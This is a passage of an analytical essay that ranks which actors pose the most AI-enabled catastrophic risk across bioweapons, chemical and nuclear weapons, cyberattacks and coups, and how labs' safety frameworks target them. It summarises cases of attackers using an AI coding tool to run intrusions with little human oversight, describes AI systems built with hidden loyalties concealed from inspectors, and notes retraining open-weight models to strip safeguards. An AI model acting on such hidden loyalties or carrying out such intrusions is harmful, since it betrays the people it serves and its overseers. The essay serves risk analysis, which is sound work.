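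Glazzard and his colleagues also point to earlier false alarms. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". The researchers know of no destructive cyberattack since then that has been confidently traced to a terrorist organisation. In the same years, terrorists killed many people with knives and vehicles. The researchers argue that money and attention devoted to imagined AI catastrophes cannot go towards stopping such attacks.

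This history is good evidence about organised groups, which have reputations to protect and a choice of methods. It is weaker evidence about a lone actor with unusual motives, and a preference for proven methods can change once somebody shows that a new one works. Broekaert and Clarke describe terrorists' adoption of a technology as clumsy experiments followed by refinement and then a sharp rise in effective use.

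By that account, the Islamic State is still near the beginning. Its supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, mostly to make propaganda. In June 2025 its Afghan branch published an article that called using AI a religious duty, then withdrew the claim. The branch's suggested uses for chatbots included generating ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones, such as better propaganda or planning. They add that small improvements can build up over time.

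### Conventional attacks

Attackers have reportedly already used AI in conventional violence. In January 2025 a serving American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to Brobst, law enforcement described it as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. A gunman who attacked a Canadian school in February 2026 allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand, and the Palm Springs bomber had allegedly asked an AI application about explosives. Brobst also cites reports that Islamic State operatives have sought AI's help with bombs, and a study that found the Nigerian group Boko Haram uses it to plan attacks and fix weapons.

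As with Palm Springs, these reports don't show that the attacks depended on AI. The Las Vegas bomber served in the US Army's special forces, so he had military training as well as access to a chatbot.

Brobst argues for a large effect by comparing pairs of attacks. The 1995 bombing of a government building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, far more than the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The Islamic State's 2015 attacks in Paris killed 130, while a shooting in San Bernardino, California, the same year killed 14. Brobst attributes most of these differences to knowledge, planning and logistics, and thinks AI could help with all three. But the Paris attackers also had a large organisation behind them, and an attacker with a better plan may still lack accomplices, weapons or nerve.

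Even if Brobst is right, this is mostly a different kind of harm from the one most of the literature discusses. It would take about 60 attacks as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing to kill 10,000 people. Brobst complains that AI companies put too little effort into preventing the likelier attacks, and that could be true whether or not AI has made an epidemic more likely.

### Whether skilled people gain more

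Trials of people with scientific training more often find a benefit, though again mostly on written tasks. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 such experts took part, and the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

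These results don't clearly show that experts gain more than novices. Novices' plans improved 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4, a larger ratio than experts achieved with the newer Opus 4.5, though the tasks were different. Novices start from such a low baseline that a small gain can produce a large ratio. A smaller improvement could matter more to an expert who is already close to succeeding.

There is also some evidence of how skilled people use AI outside trials. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic blocked the conversations and published the cases in September 2026. Research that could help someone make a weapon can also have a legitimate purpose, so the cases are not evidence of mass-casualty intent. They do show that the people asking the most worrying questions are sometimes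 trained scientists, whereas most trials have concentrated on novices.

If skilled people do gain more from AI, they could become a larger share of the threat from lone actors. Righetti estimated that PhDs accounted for 69% of expected attacks before the hypothetical AI and 17% afterwards. Suppose instead that AI doubles PhDs' chance of success, roughly as in Anthropic's trial with Opus 4.5, and makes everyone else 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in Active Site's pooled estimate. With no change in intent, the PhDs' share would rise from 69% to 76%, and they would account for about 85% of the increase in attacks. This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats a score on a written task as a chance of success in the laboratory, but its inputs are closer to measured results than the elevenfold gain in Righetti's scenario.

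Chan and colleagues also think lone actors mainly gain information from AI, which they may be unable to use, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills to put it into practice. States have less room to improve, but even a modest gain could matter more when a government already has specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

Hardly anyone has tested this. Righetti writes that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice trying to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. Trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than students, the research could be dangerous, and it isn't obvious how to measure success at something nobody has done.

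## How the ranking changes with the kind of harm

The type of actor that poses the greatest risk with biological weapons may not pose the greatest risk for other kinds of harm. The ranking depends largely on whether the damage spreads by itself, whether the attack needs scarce materials, and whether the attacker gains anything from it.

An attacker's resources matter less when the damage spreads by itself. A government with a thousand times a lone actor's budget can make far more poison, but an epidemic grows from person to person, and its final size depends much less on who started it. In the basic formula, every class of actor therefore does roughly the same harm if it succeeds, so the ranking depends on the number of actors in each class, their intent and their skill.

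Attacks that require scarce materials favour states, because money and territory help an actor obtain the materials and knowledge does not. The prospect of gain makes motive far more common, since greed or ambition is enough and nobody has to want mass death. But people who hope to enjoy a gain also have something to lose, so they usually avoid attacks that would put it at risk.

### Disease, chemicals and nuclear weapons

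A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, can be made without very rare materials and benefits almost nobody. Amodei worries about biology more than any other area, partly because a pathogen spreads unaided while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He also quotes Bill Joy's warning that this century's dangerous technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need large facilities or rare raw materials.

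Few actors would gain from a massive biological attack, and this also affects the ranking. Amodei sees some chance of international cooperation against bioterrorism because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The main remaining threats are private people who want destruction for its own sake and states that lose control of a weapon. It is unclear which poses the greater risk, because estimates of intent, of AI's help and of laboratory leaks all vary enormously.

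States are much more likely to cause a chemical catastrophe, although organised groups account for most chemical plots and attacks outside war. Chemical weapons do not spread from victim to victim, so the number of deaths depends on how much of the agent an attacker can make and deliver. Aum Shinrikyo's three nerve-agent attacks killed 20 people, and at that average a group would need 1,500 attacks to kill 10,000. Iraq's armed forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988.

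For nuclear weapons, the scarcity of material is almost enough to rank states first. Joy described the material as "effectively unavailable" to anyone outside a large programme. If a group has a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining enough of it, the group's overall chance of success cannot exceed one in a million, even if an AI system makes every other step certain to succeed. Only a state's help or failure would let the group get round this obstacle. Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons is frightening because it removes this constraint.

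### Who uses AI for cyberattacks

Some malicious software spreads by itself, but owners can disconnect infected computers and restore lost data, whereas deaths are irreversible. Cyberattacks use cheap tools and need no rare materials, and many people profit from them, so every class of actor carries them out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that state and non-state attackers at all skill levels were already using AI, though it expected the effects to be uneven.

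Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a suspected state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool for espionage in September 2025. The group tried to break into about 30 companies and government agencies worldwide and succeeded in some cases, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The group used AI to carry out the intrusions with little human intervention, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked AI for advice.

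Criminals and individuals soon worked the same way. The table compares four cases that Anthropic detected between December 2025 and August 2026 and published in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Actor | Main targets | Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Intelligence | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data |
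| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies, including an airline and a technology provider | Extortion | Reached tens of millions of passenger records and stole over a terabyte from the technology provider |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Money | Sought $1.5–2.5 million for one victim's data |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Politics | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

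Anthropic concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, so the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. This fits a separate analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, in which the most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how well they organised AI systems to work together. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts also see attackers with few resources gaining the reach of a state.

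Another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations, is hard to classify. At least two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan. The group collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence, but concentrated its most hands-on intrusions on Chinese victims. It could have been working for a government, hoping to sell to one, or practising for a career.

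These cases are better evidence that AI helps weak actors catch up than any available for biology. An AI system can do most of the work of a computer intrusion, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual, and nobody knows how many unskilled users tried something similar and failed. The attackers in the table also mostly stole data, and a weak actor who can do that as well as a state is still far from matching the state's ability to cause a catastrophe.

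### Why states and criminals usually stop short

States lead in attacks on essential services, at least in Britain. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports a lecture by Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre. His agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and it believed states were behind about 75% of them. The figure doesn't measure harm, so a spy who quietly enters a power company's network counts the same as a criminal who shuts the company down.

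Governments spy freely because the expected penalty is small. Suppose stolen secrets are worth 2 units to a government, the victim identifies the thief half the time and retaliates in one in five of those cases, and retaliation, such as sanctions, does 5 units of damage. The expected loss is only 0.5 units. If the same government killed thousands of people by attacking a power grid, its expected loss would be closer to the 72 units in the earlier example of a secure government facing clear evidence. A government can therefore be among the world's most frequent attackers and still be very unlikely to attempt mass killing.

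Nobody has fixed the level at which serious retaliation begins, so a government could misjudge it. Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The attack could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). The NCSC thinks that China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and that it very probably intends to. That could be a plan for wartime, when the threat of retaliation would be a much weaker deterrent.

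Criminals have a different reason for restraint. Extortion works only if the victim can pay and believes that paying will end the trouble. The criminal in Anthropic's report demanded $1.5–2.5 million, an amount a company could pay. Killing thousands of people would not have raised the ransom much, and it would have drawn in intelligence services and armies as well as the police. Some ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, but their business was selling and ransoming data.

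An extortionist could in principle earn far more by threatening mass destruction than by threatening to publish data. However, the extortionist would have to prove that they could carry out the threat, and a government that paid would invite further demands. The government would also have every reason to hunt the extortionist down afterwards.

Criminals, like weapons laboratories, could still cause a disaster through carelessness. Constantin reports that the NCSC thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. A gang that only wanted to lock a company's files might cut off a service that hospitals depend on. The damage so far has been mainly economic. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC says it contributed to weak British growth that quarter.

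Lone actors who want destruction for its own sake have no profits to lose, so AI could matter most for them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' fundamental goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If that is right, AI will make the few who already want mass death more capable, while most attackers will keep stealing secrets and money.

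A lone actor would struggle to kill on a large scale with cyberattacks. Amodei thinks they are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, and that defence has a better chance of keeping up. To cause thousands of deaths, an attacker would probably have to keep essential services down for a long time while engineers worked to restore them, which favours a state with large teams and years of preparation. AI agents could supply some of that labour. In December 2026 the NCSC titled a publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, so any ranking based on earlier cases could soon be out of date.

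### Seizing power

People who want to take over a country are motivated entirely by what they would gain. The scarce resource is access to the most capable AI systems and the chips that run them, which only a few governments and companies control. The harm does not spread by itself, but rulers can use the power they already have to gain more.

Amodei says we should worry about the use of AI to seize or wield power "likely substantially more so" than about its use by individuals and small groups for destruction. He lists the actors who concern him in order of severity:

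1. the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state;
2. democracies with advanced AI, whose leaders could get round the usual checks because AI tools need so few people to run them;
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres;
4. AI companies, which have the technology and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

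Amodei's list includes no terrorists or lone attackers. He has a commercial interest in part of the ranking, since Anthropic has Chinese competitors, but he also includes companies like his own.

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the people most likely to attempt a coup are the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These people do not fit neatly into three classes of actor. A company is an organised group with far more money than any terrorist organisation, and a president who overthrows the constitution uses the state's powers against the state.

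Forethought's argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to carry out policy and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.6%. If AI could replace all but five of them, the chance would be 77%. (The numbers are invented, and real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, but the effect of a smaller group would be similar.)

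Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- The head of an AI project could have its systems built with a hidden loyalty, which they would keep when governments and armies later adopted them.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to out-plan and overpower everyone else.

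Each of these makes the others easier. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from inspectors with weaker tools. A plotter would not need to control a whole army, because small forces have succeeded in coups when they could stop other units from intervening.

Deterrence is also weaker against coups than against mass killing. A government that kills a million foreigners invites retaliation because it has succeeded. Coup plotters are punished only if they fail, because success gives them control of the courts and the police. Suppose a plotter values success at 100 units and failure at minus 100. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth minus 80, so a selfish plotter would not try. If AI raises the chance to 60%, the attempt is worth plus 20. Better AI could therefore lead to more attempts even if nobody became more ambitious.

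Other countries might not be able to deter a takeover that crossed borders. Amodei fears that powerful AI could find ways to disable a rival's nuclear forces. A government could also extend its control through surveillance and propaganda without giving its victims a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

Forethought also explains why the resulting dictatorship could last. Dictators normally depend on allies who may turn against them, but a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace those allies too and leave the systems to pursue the same goals far into the future. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, that country might then dominate the rest of the world.

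The coup scenarios that Forethought published in April 2025 depend on AI far beyond the systems of that time, and some also depend on armies giving machines the power to act alone. Amodei noted in 2026 that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if many rivals had equally capable AI. Its scenarios and mechanisms make a strong case that a few well-placed people could become very dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how often such a coup would happen.

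### Malevolent leaders

Very few people want to kill at random, but many want power. Some of them also have personality traits that make them more willing to harm others. Psychologists usually study four of these:

- sadism, or enjoyment of other people's suffering;
- psychopathy, which includes a lack of empathy and guilt;
- Machiavellianism, the readiness to use people strategically;
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and entitlement.

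Malevolent traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree, so any line between malevolent people and others is partly arbitrary. Estimates suggest that at least 2% of people meet common definitions of psychopathy, and a similar share meet those of narcissistic personality disorder. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves.

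If 3% of people have a worrying level of these traits, and twenty people are in a position to seize power with AI, the chance that at least one of them is malevolent is 46%. If power attracts such people, doubling the rate to 6%, the chance rises to 71%. Righetti's rate of intent for STEM graduates, by contrast, is 0.03 per million a year. Having these traits is not the same as attempting a coup, but the figures suggest that a shortage of people with the motive would offer little protection against abuse of power.

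There are good reasons to expect malevolent people to be overrepresented among the powerful. They may want power more, have fewer scruples about how they get it and be more reluctant to give it up. Narcissists can be charming, and people with malevolent traits often hide them. But the impulsiveness that often goes with psychopathy is a handicap in a long career. The evidence on these traits is also much better for the general population than for presidents or chief executives.

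Screening leaders for malice would not remove the danger. Joseph Stalin probably had strong malevolent traits, but he also seems to have sincerely believed in communism, and he risked prison and death for it before he had any power. A leader with no unusual traits could also seize power, honestly believing that a rival would do something worse with it.

A malevolent leader also increases the risk of the other kinds of harm. Deterrence depends on a government caring about what retaliation would do to its country. A ruler who cared only about personal survival might accept enormous losses among the population, and could control both the weapons programme and the AI.

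### Comparing lost freedom with deaths

One objection to including seizure of power in the ranking is that it is a different kind of harm from deaths. A coup might kill nobody on the day, and its main harm could be that millions of people lose their freedom for generations. There is no agreed way to convert that loss into deaths, so a ranking that puts both on one scale may simply reflect how much its author values liberty.

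The objection is right that no single number can settle the matter. But governments and companies still have to divide limited money and attention between preventing epidemics and preventing coups, and any division implies a view of which matters more, even if they decline to compare the two and leave that view unstated.

A break-even calculation makes the two risks easier to compare. Righetti's ranges imply an average of at least 40,000 deaths a year from epidemics caused by lone actors with the hypothetical AI. Suppose the chance of a successful AI-enabled coup in a major country is one in a thousand each year, an invented figure. The two risks are then equal if such a coup is as bad as 40 million deaths. If the chance is one in a hundred, the break-even figure falls to 4 million. People can disagree about exactly how bad a lasting dictatorship would be and still agree on whether it would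 be worse than the break-even figure. Some of the harm would also be deaths, since rulers whom nobody can remove have often killed on a vast scale.

The table below gives the class of actor that probably accounts for most of the expected harm from each kind of catastrophic event. For cyberattacks in particular, a different class may cause most of the everyday damage.

| Kind of harm | Limiting factor | Class that leads | Confidence |
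|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading disease | Skill, persistence and rare intent | Unclear: states or lone actors | Low |
| Chemical weapons | Quantity and delivery | States | Moderate |
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce material | States | High |
| Cyberattack | Fear of retaliation, and the difficulty of causing deaths | States | Moderate |
| Seizure of power | Access to the most capable AI, and other people's cooperation | State leaders, then heads of AI companies | Moderate on who, low on how likely |

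## From shares of risk to priorities

The benefit of guarding against a class of actor is its share of the risk multiplied by the fraction of that share that safeguards would remove. The class that poses the greatest risk is therefore not necessarily the one to guard against first. If nobody can reduce a risk, spending money on it has no benefit, however large the risk is. Arguments for starting with individuals, with groups and states, or with well-funded weapons developers all depend on both numbers, but people who make them often discuss only one.

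### The case for starting with individuals

For biological catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, Snyder-Beattie attributes about 80% of the risk to non-state actors (range 65–95%), 15% to state programmes (5–25%) and 5% to accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists (1–10%). He gives civilian accidents a small share because he thinks such a deadly weapon would take deliberate design, and he knows of only one civilian research project that might have been an exception. He warns that these estimates rest largely on intuition. They also leave out AI systems acting on their own, which he thinks might come to outweigh all three sources.

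He concludes that the priority should be to keep poorly resourced actors away from future biological weapons. He suggests doing this by screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving the safeguards on AI models, and spending more on intelligence and on disrupting plots. These measures, he adds, may also be among the easiest to achieve, especially compared with verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

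The split also affects which research is worth doing. Scientists sometimes propose to study a danger and publish the results so that nobody else creates it by accident. Suppose such a warning halved the risk of civilian accidents, removing 2.5 percentage points of the total risk. If it also gave malicious people ideas that raised the non-state risk by just over 3%, publishing would do more harm than good. Snyder-Beattie thinks such projects are usually not worth the risk.

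An 80% share for non-state actors doesn't by itself make lone actors the top priority, because Snyder-Beattie does not separate them from organised groups. At Righetti's rates of intent, lone actors make fewer than twice as many year-long attempts as groups like Aum Shinrikyo. If a group's attempt were five times as likely to succeed as a lone actor's, groups would account for more than 70% of the successes.

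The split is also partly a forecast, because Snyder-Beattie expects technology, including AI, to give terrorists abilities they have lacked. Righetti's model gives this some support, since in it the least able people have the most to gain from AI. But the model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, and someone who could cause one might be far from able to kill a substantial fraction of humanity.

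Safeguards against lone actors could be worth having even if another class posed a much greater risk. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in the scenario at about $100 billion. Safeguards that prevented 30% of them would be worth $30 billion a year. If all the rates of intent were 30 times too high, the same safeguards would be worth about $1 billion a year, which could still exceed their cost.

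### The case for looking harder at groups and states

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise AI safety work for fixating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They welcome companies' attention to pandemics but think it has left other attackers and weapons neglected.

Their complaint about weapons is the easier one to check. Making a chemical weapon or a bomb involves different steps from making a virus, so testing whether a model helps with viruses reveals little about whether it helps with the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is open to this criticism. It promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to put more effort into biology, but it doesn't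 make a biology test informative about chemistry.

Hersman and Nelson also want more attention to likelier attacks, not just the most apocalyptic ones. But likelier attacks don't necessarily contribute more expected harm. A chemical attack that killed 100 people would have to be 100 times as likely as an epidemic that killed 10,000 to contribute as much, and 25,000 times as likely as one that killed 2.5 million.

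A better argument for watching smaller threats is that someone who asks an AI system about chemicals or explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later. A safety system that reacts only to signs of a pandemic would miss that warning. The history is mixed, since Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first and turned to chemical ones when those failed. But people who seek one such weapon sometimes seek another, so the warning is useful whichever comes first.

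Hersman and Nelson say less about how large the threat from groups and states is than about why companies have not examined it. Companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand these actors. Governments have that intelligence but don't fully understand what the models can do, and they cannot see which users are behaving suspiciously. Hersman and Nelson therefore propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would combine government intelligence with what companies know about their models and users.

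This does not establish that groups or states should come first. That would require evidence that AI adds a lot to what these actors can already do, and that a company or government could prevent much of the increase. But almost nobody has tested how much AI helps a well-equipped expert team, so the argument for testing this is strong. A small improvement in a state's chance of success could matter more than a large improvement in a novice's, and tests on novices would not detect it.

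Partnerships with governments have a drawback that Hersman and Nelson do not discuss. If heads of state are among the actors most likely to seize power with AI, a system that shows a government what each person asks AI could help them do so. Independent oversight would reduce that danger but not remove it.

### The case for intelligence work

Montague argues that only deliberate, well-resourced developers could make a novel agent that spreads, and this leads to different priorities. An organisation rich enough to test how such an agent spreads could easily afford to get round controls on access to biological tools, including DNA screening. Montague therefore thinks these controls only ever made sense against accidental or poorly resourced developers, who in his model are not a serious threat.

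He also thinks broad controls do some harm. They slow legitimate researchers who develop vaccines and treatments, and they encourage malicious organisations to avoid ordinary suppliers, where investigators would be more likely to notice them. Large-scale testing is expensive and leaves traces, so he would concentrate on helping police and intelligence agencies find it.

Snyder-Beattie and Montague disagree about DNA screening because they disagree about who could carry out an attack. Suppose screening halves the risk from poorly resourced actors and does not reduce the risk from anyone else. If those actors account for 60% of the total risk, screening removes 30% of it. If they account for 1%, screening removes 0.5%, and the burden on legitimate research might well outweigh the benefit. Montague's position is also weaker for known agents, because an attacker would not have to test them in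 the same way. A supplier that screens its customers also has a record of suspicious orders, which could help the investigators Montague wants to support.

Better intelligence is attractive partly because people who disagree about the main threat all recommend it. Snyder-Beattie wants it to catch terrorists, Montague to find weapons developers, and Hersman and Nelson to understand states and groups. But American intelligence missed the rise of Aum Shinrikyo and greatly underestimated the Soviet programme. Lone actors are even harder to find, because someone who works alone for a month may leave no evidence except an AI company's record of their questions.

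### Why the largest share need not come first

An invented example shows how much the order of priorities depends on what safeguards can do. Suppose that available safeguards would remove 30% of the risk from non-state actors but only 2% of the risk from states, and that civilian accidents remain at 5% of the total risk throughout.

| Non-state share | State share | Removed from non-state risk | Removed from state risk | First priority |
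|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 24 points | 0.3 points | Non-state actors |
| 50% | 45% | 15 points | 0.9 points | Non-state actors |
| 15% | 80% | 4.5 points | 1.6 points | Non-state actors |
| 5% | 90% | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | States |

Non-state actors are the first priority under Snyder-Beattie's split and also when the two shares are nearly reversed. States come first only if their share of the risk is more than 15 times the non-state share, because the safeguards against them are one-fifteenth as effective. Two people could therefore disagree about who poses the greater risk and still agree on what to do first. If the non-state safeguards work mainly against individuals, as limits on public AI models do, individuals are the first priority in the first three rows.

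The order of priorities is more sensitive to the effectiveness of safeguards. When states account for 80% of the risk, they become the first priority if safeguards against them can remove more than 5.6% of the state risk. Under Snyder-Beattie's split, non-state actors would remain the first priority even if safeguards removed all 15 points of state risk, because safeguards against non-state actors would remove 24 points. The order would change only if the non-state safeguards were much less effective. If they removed 10% of the non-state risk instead of 30%, the benefit would fall to 8 points, and safeguards that removed more than 53% of the state risk would take priority.

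Most of the state risk in Snyder-Beattie's estimate comes from accidents and unauthorised releases, so the best way to reduce it may be to make laboratories safer rather than to threaten stronger retaliation. If these releases account for 80% of the 15 points, preventing half of them would remove 6 points, while preventing half of deliberate state attacks would remove 1.5. But outsiders can't easily improve safety in a laboratory that a government denies having, which is one reason to expect state safeguards to perform badly.

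Cost can also reverse the order of priorities. When non-state actors account for 15% of the risk, safeguards against them remove 2.8 times as much risk as safeguards against states. If they cost more than 2.8 times as much, each dollar spent on safeguards against states removes more risk. When the non-state share is 80%, safeguards against non-state actors would have to cost 80 times as much before the order changed.

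The best use of new money depends on what governments and companies have already done. Suppose the first set of non-state safeguards is in place and the next set would remove only 3% of the remaining non-state risk. If non-state actors originally accounted for 15 points of risk, 10.5 are left and the next set would remove about 0.3. State safeguards that are not yet in place would remove 1.6 points, so they now take priority. Under the 80/15 split, where non-state actors account for 80 points, the next non-state set would remove 1.7 points, still more than the state safeguards would.

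These percentages are invented, and there is little good evidence for real ones. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected stronger AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening to remove about two-thirds of the risk in one scenario. But they were judging a hypothetical world, and their field has predicted the effects of AI badly.

Institutions will also have different priorities. A foreign ministry can negotiate over another country's laboratories but can't filter conversations with a chatbot, and an AI company is in the opposite position. The company could reasonably start with lone actors while the ministry starts with states, even if both accept the same estimate of total risk.

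### What limits on public AI models can reach

AI companies control access to their models in two main ways. They can refuse or block dangerous requests, and they can protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Blocking requests works mainly against individuals, who usually depend on a service someone else runs. A state can train its own model, run a downloaded one or try to steal a better one. A government with a weapons programme also has experts who can do without the answers a public chatbot refuses to give. Some organised groups could rent computers and hire people to adapt a model, but many of their members will use the same chatbots as everyone else.

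States sometimes use public models. The suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught spying in 2025 used Anthropic's coding tool. Monitoring can therefore expose some state activity and make it less convenient, but a determined government can switch to an unmonitored model.

Security against model theft matters more for stopping states and capable groups. It does little to stop novices, who are unlikely to break into a leading AI company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its recommended security for models with dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities partly on this reasoning. The company argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain the most from such a model probably could not pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of a cybercrime syndicate.

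That reasoning is sound if weak actors are the main danger. If giving a state modest help would add more expected harm than giving a novice a lot of help, the model needs protection from much more capable thieves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stronger security once a model could help a well-resourced team develop new weapons, roughly enough for a company to resist the ordinary operations of a leading cyber power.

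### Open-weight models

Open-weight models undermine limits on public services because anyone can download them. As Zhang points out, once the weights are public, a developer cannot recall them, monitor how people use them or switch them off. Users can also remove outside filters and retrain a model to undo its safe behaviour. Google DeepMind cites the same danger as a reason companies must protect weights from release or unauthorised changes.

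The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed considerably. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models lag by six months to a year. On some tests they had caught up by early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests and roughly matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, matched or beat every earlier model at searching and browsing the web.

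None of these results measures the lag in help with biological weapons. The closest evidence Zhang reports is from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. On questions about practical biology and fixing failed experiments, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The test used written questions, so the scores do not show that the models would help a novice in a laboratory.

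Closed companies can achieve less on their own if open-weight models catch up quickly. Suppose the companies' safeguards prevent all of the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in Righetti's scenario, but an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards appears six months later. The safeguards would then have prevented about 6,000 expected deaths. With a three-month lag, they would prevent only about 3,000. The delay could prevent more deaths than this if governments used it to improve screening or vaccines.

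Some protection would remain after the open-weight model appeared. Running a large model requires expensive computers or a hosting company, and a hosting company can add its own filters. Many lone actors would keep using the service they knew best. Better-organised actors could switch more easily, so open-weight models may help groups more than their public availability suggests.

The invented safeguards example can include this effect. If a share of the non-state risk moves to open-weight models that the safeguards can't reach, the 30% reduction shrinks in proportion. When non-state actors account for 15% of the total risk and states for 80%, states become the first priority once about 64% of the non-state risk has moved. If non-state actors account for 80% and states for 15%, almost 99% of it would have to move. A person who thinks states pose most of the risk therefore has more reason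 to change priorities because of open-weight models.

Open-weight models also affect how companies with closed models judge their own releases. Google DeepMind considers whether another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, because a new release would then add less risk. This reasoning is correct for one release but could lead every company to relax its safeguards in response to the least careful one. Anthropic allows a similar argument but requires explicit approval from its board and an oversight trust when a decision relies heavily on it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

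Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published which actors they were trying to guard against. Unlike closed companies, these developers cannot correct a mistake after release, so in that respect their choices matter more.

### Whom the leading companies plan for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all start with relatively weak actors when they define dangerous biological and chemical abilities, but they differ in how they treat more capable actors. OpenAI's safety rules date from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described them as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Google DeepMind's rules appeared in April 2026, and Anthropic's took effect that July.

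| Danger level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower biological or chemical level | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Low- to medium-resourced actors who could do significant harm |
| Higher biological or chemical level | Experts, or anyone if the model can do the work itself | Well-resourced teams | Low- to medium-resourced actors who could do severe harm |
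| Cyberattack | No class in the definitions | No separate threshold | No class in the definition, but states in the reasoning |
| Automated AI research | No class | All users, including those backed by leading states, and company insiders | Threat actors in general |

In the first two rows, Google DeepMind also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Its levels there differ in the amount of harm, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels go from less capable users to more capable ones.

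OpenAI set the lower level because it expects help for novices to make attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent. At the higher level, an expert could develop a new threat that might kill millions, and society would have few defences ready. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the lower level, and says it will stop further development at the higher level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

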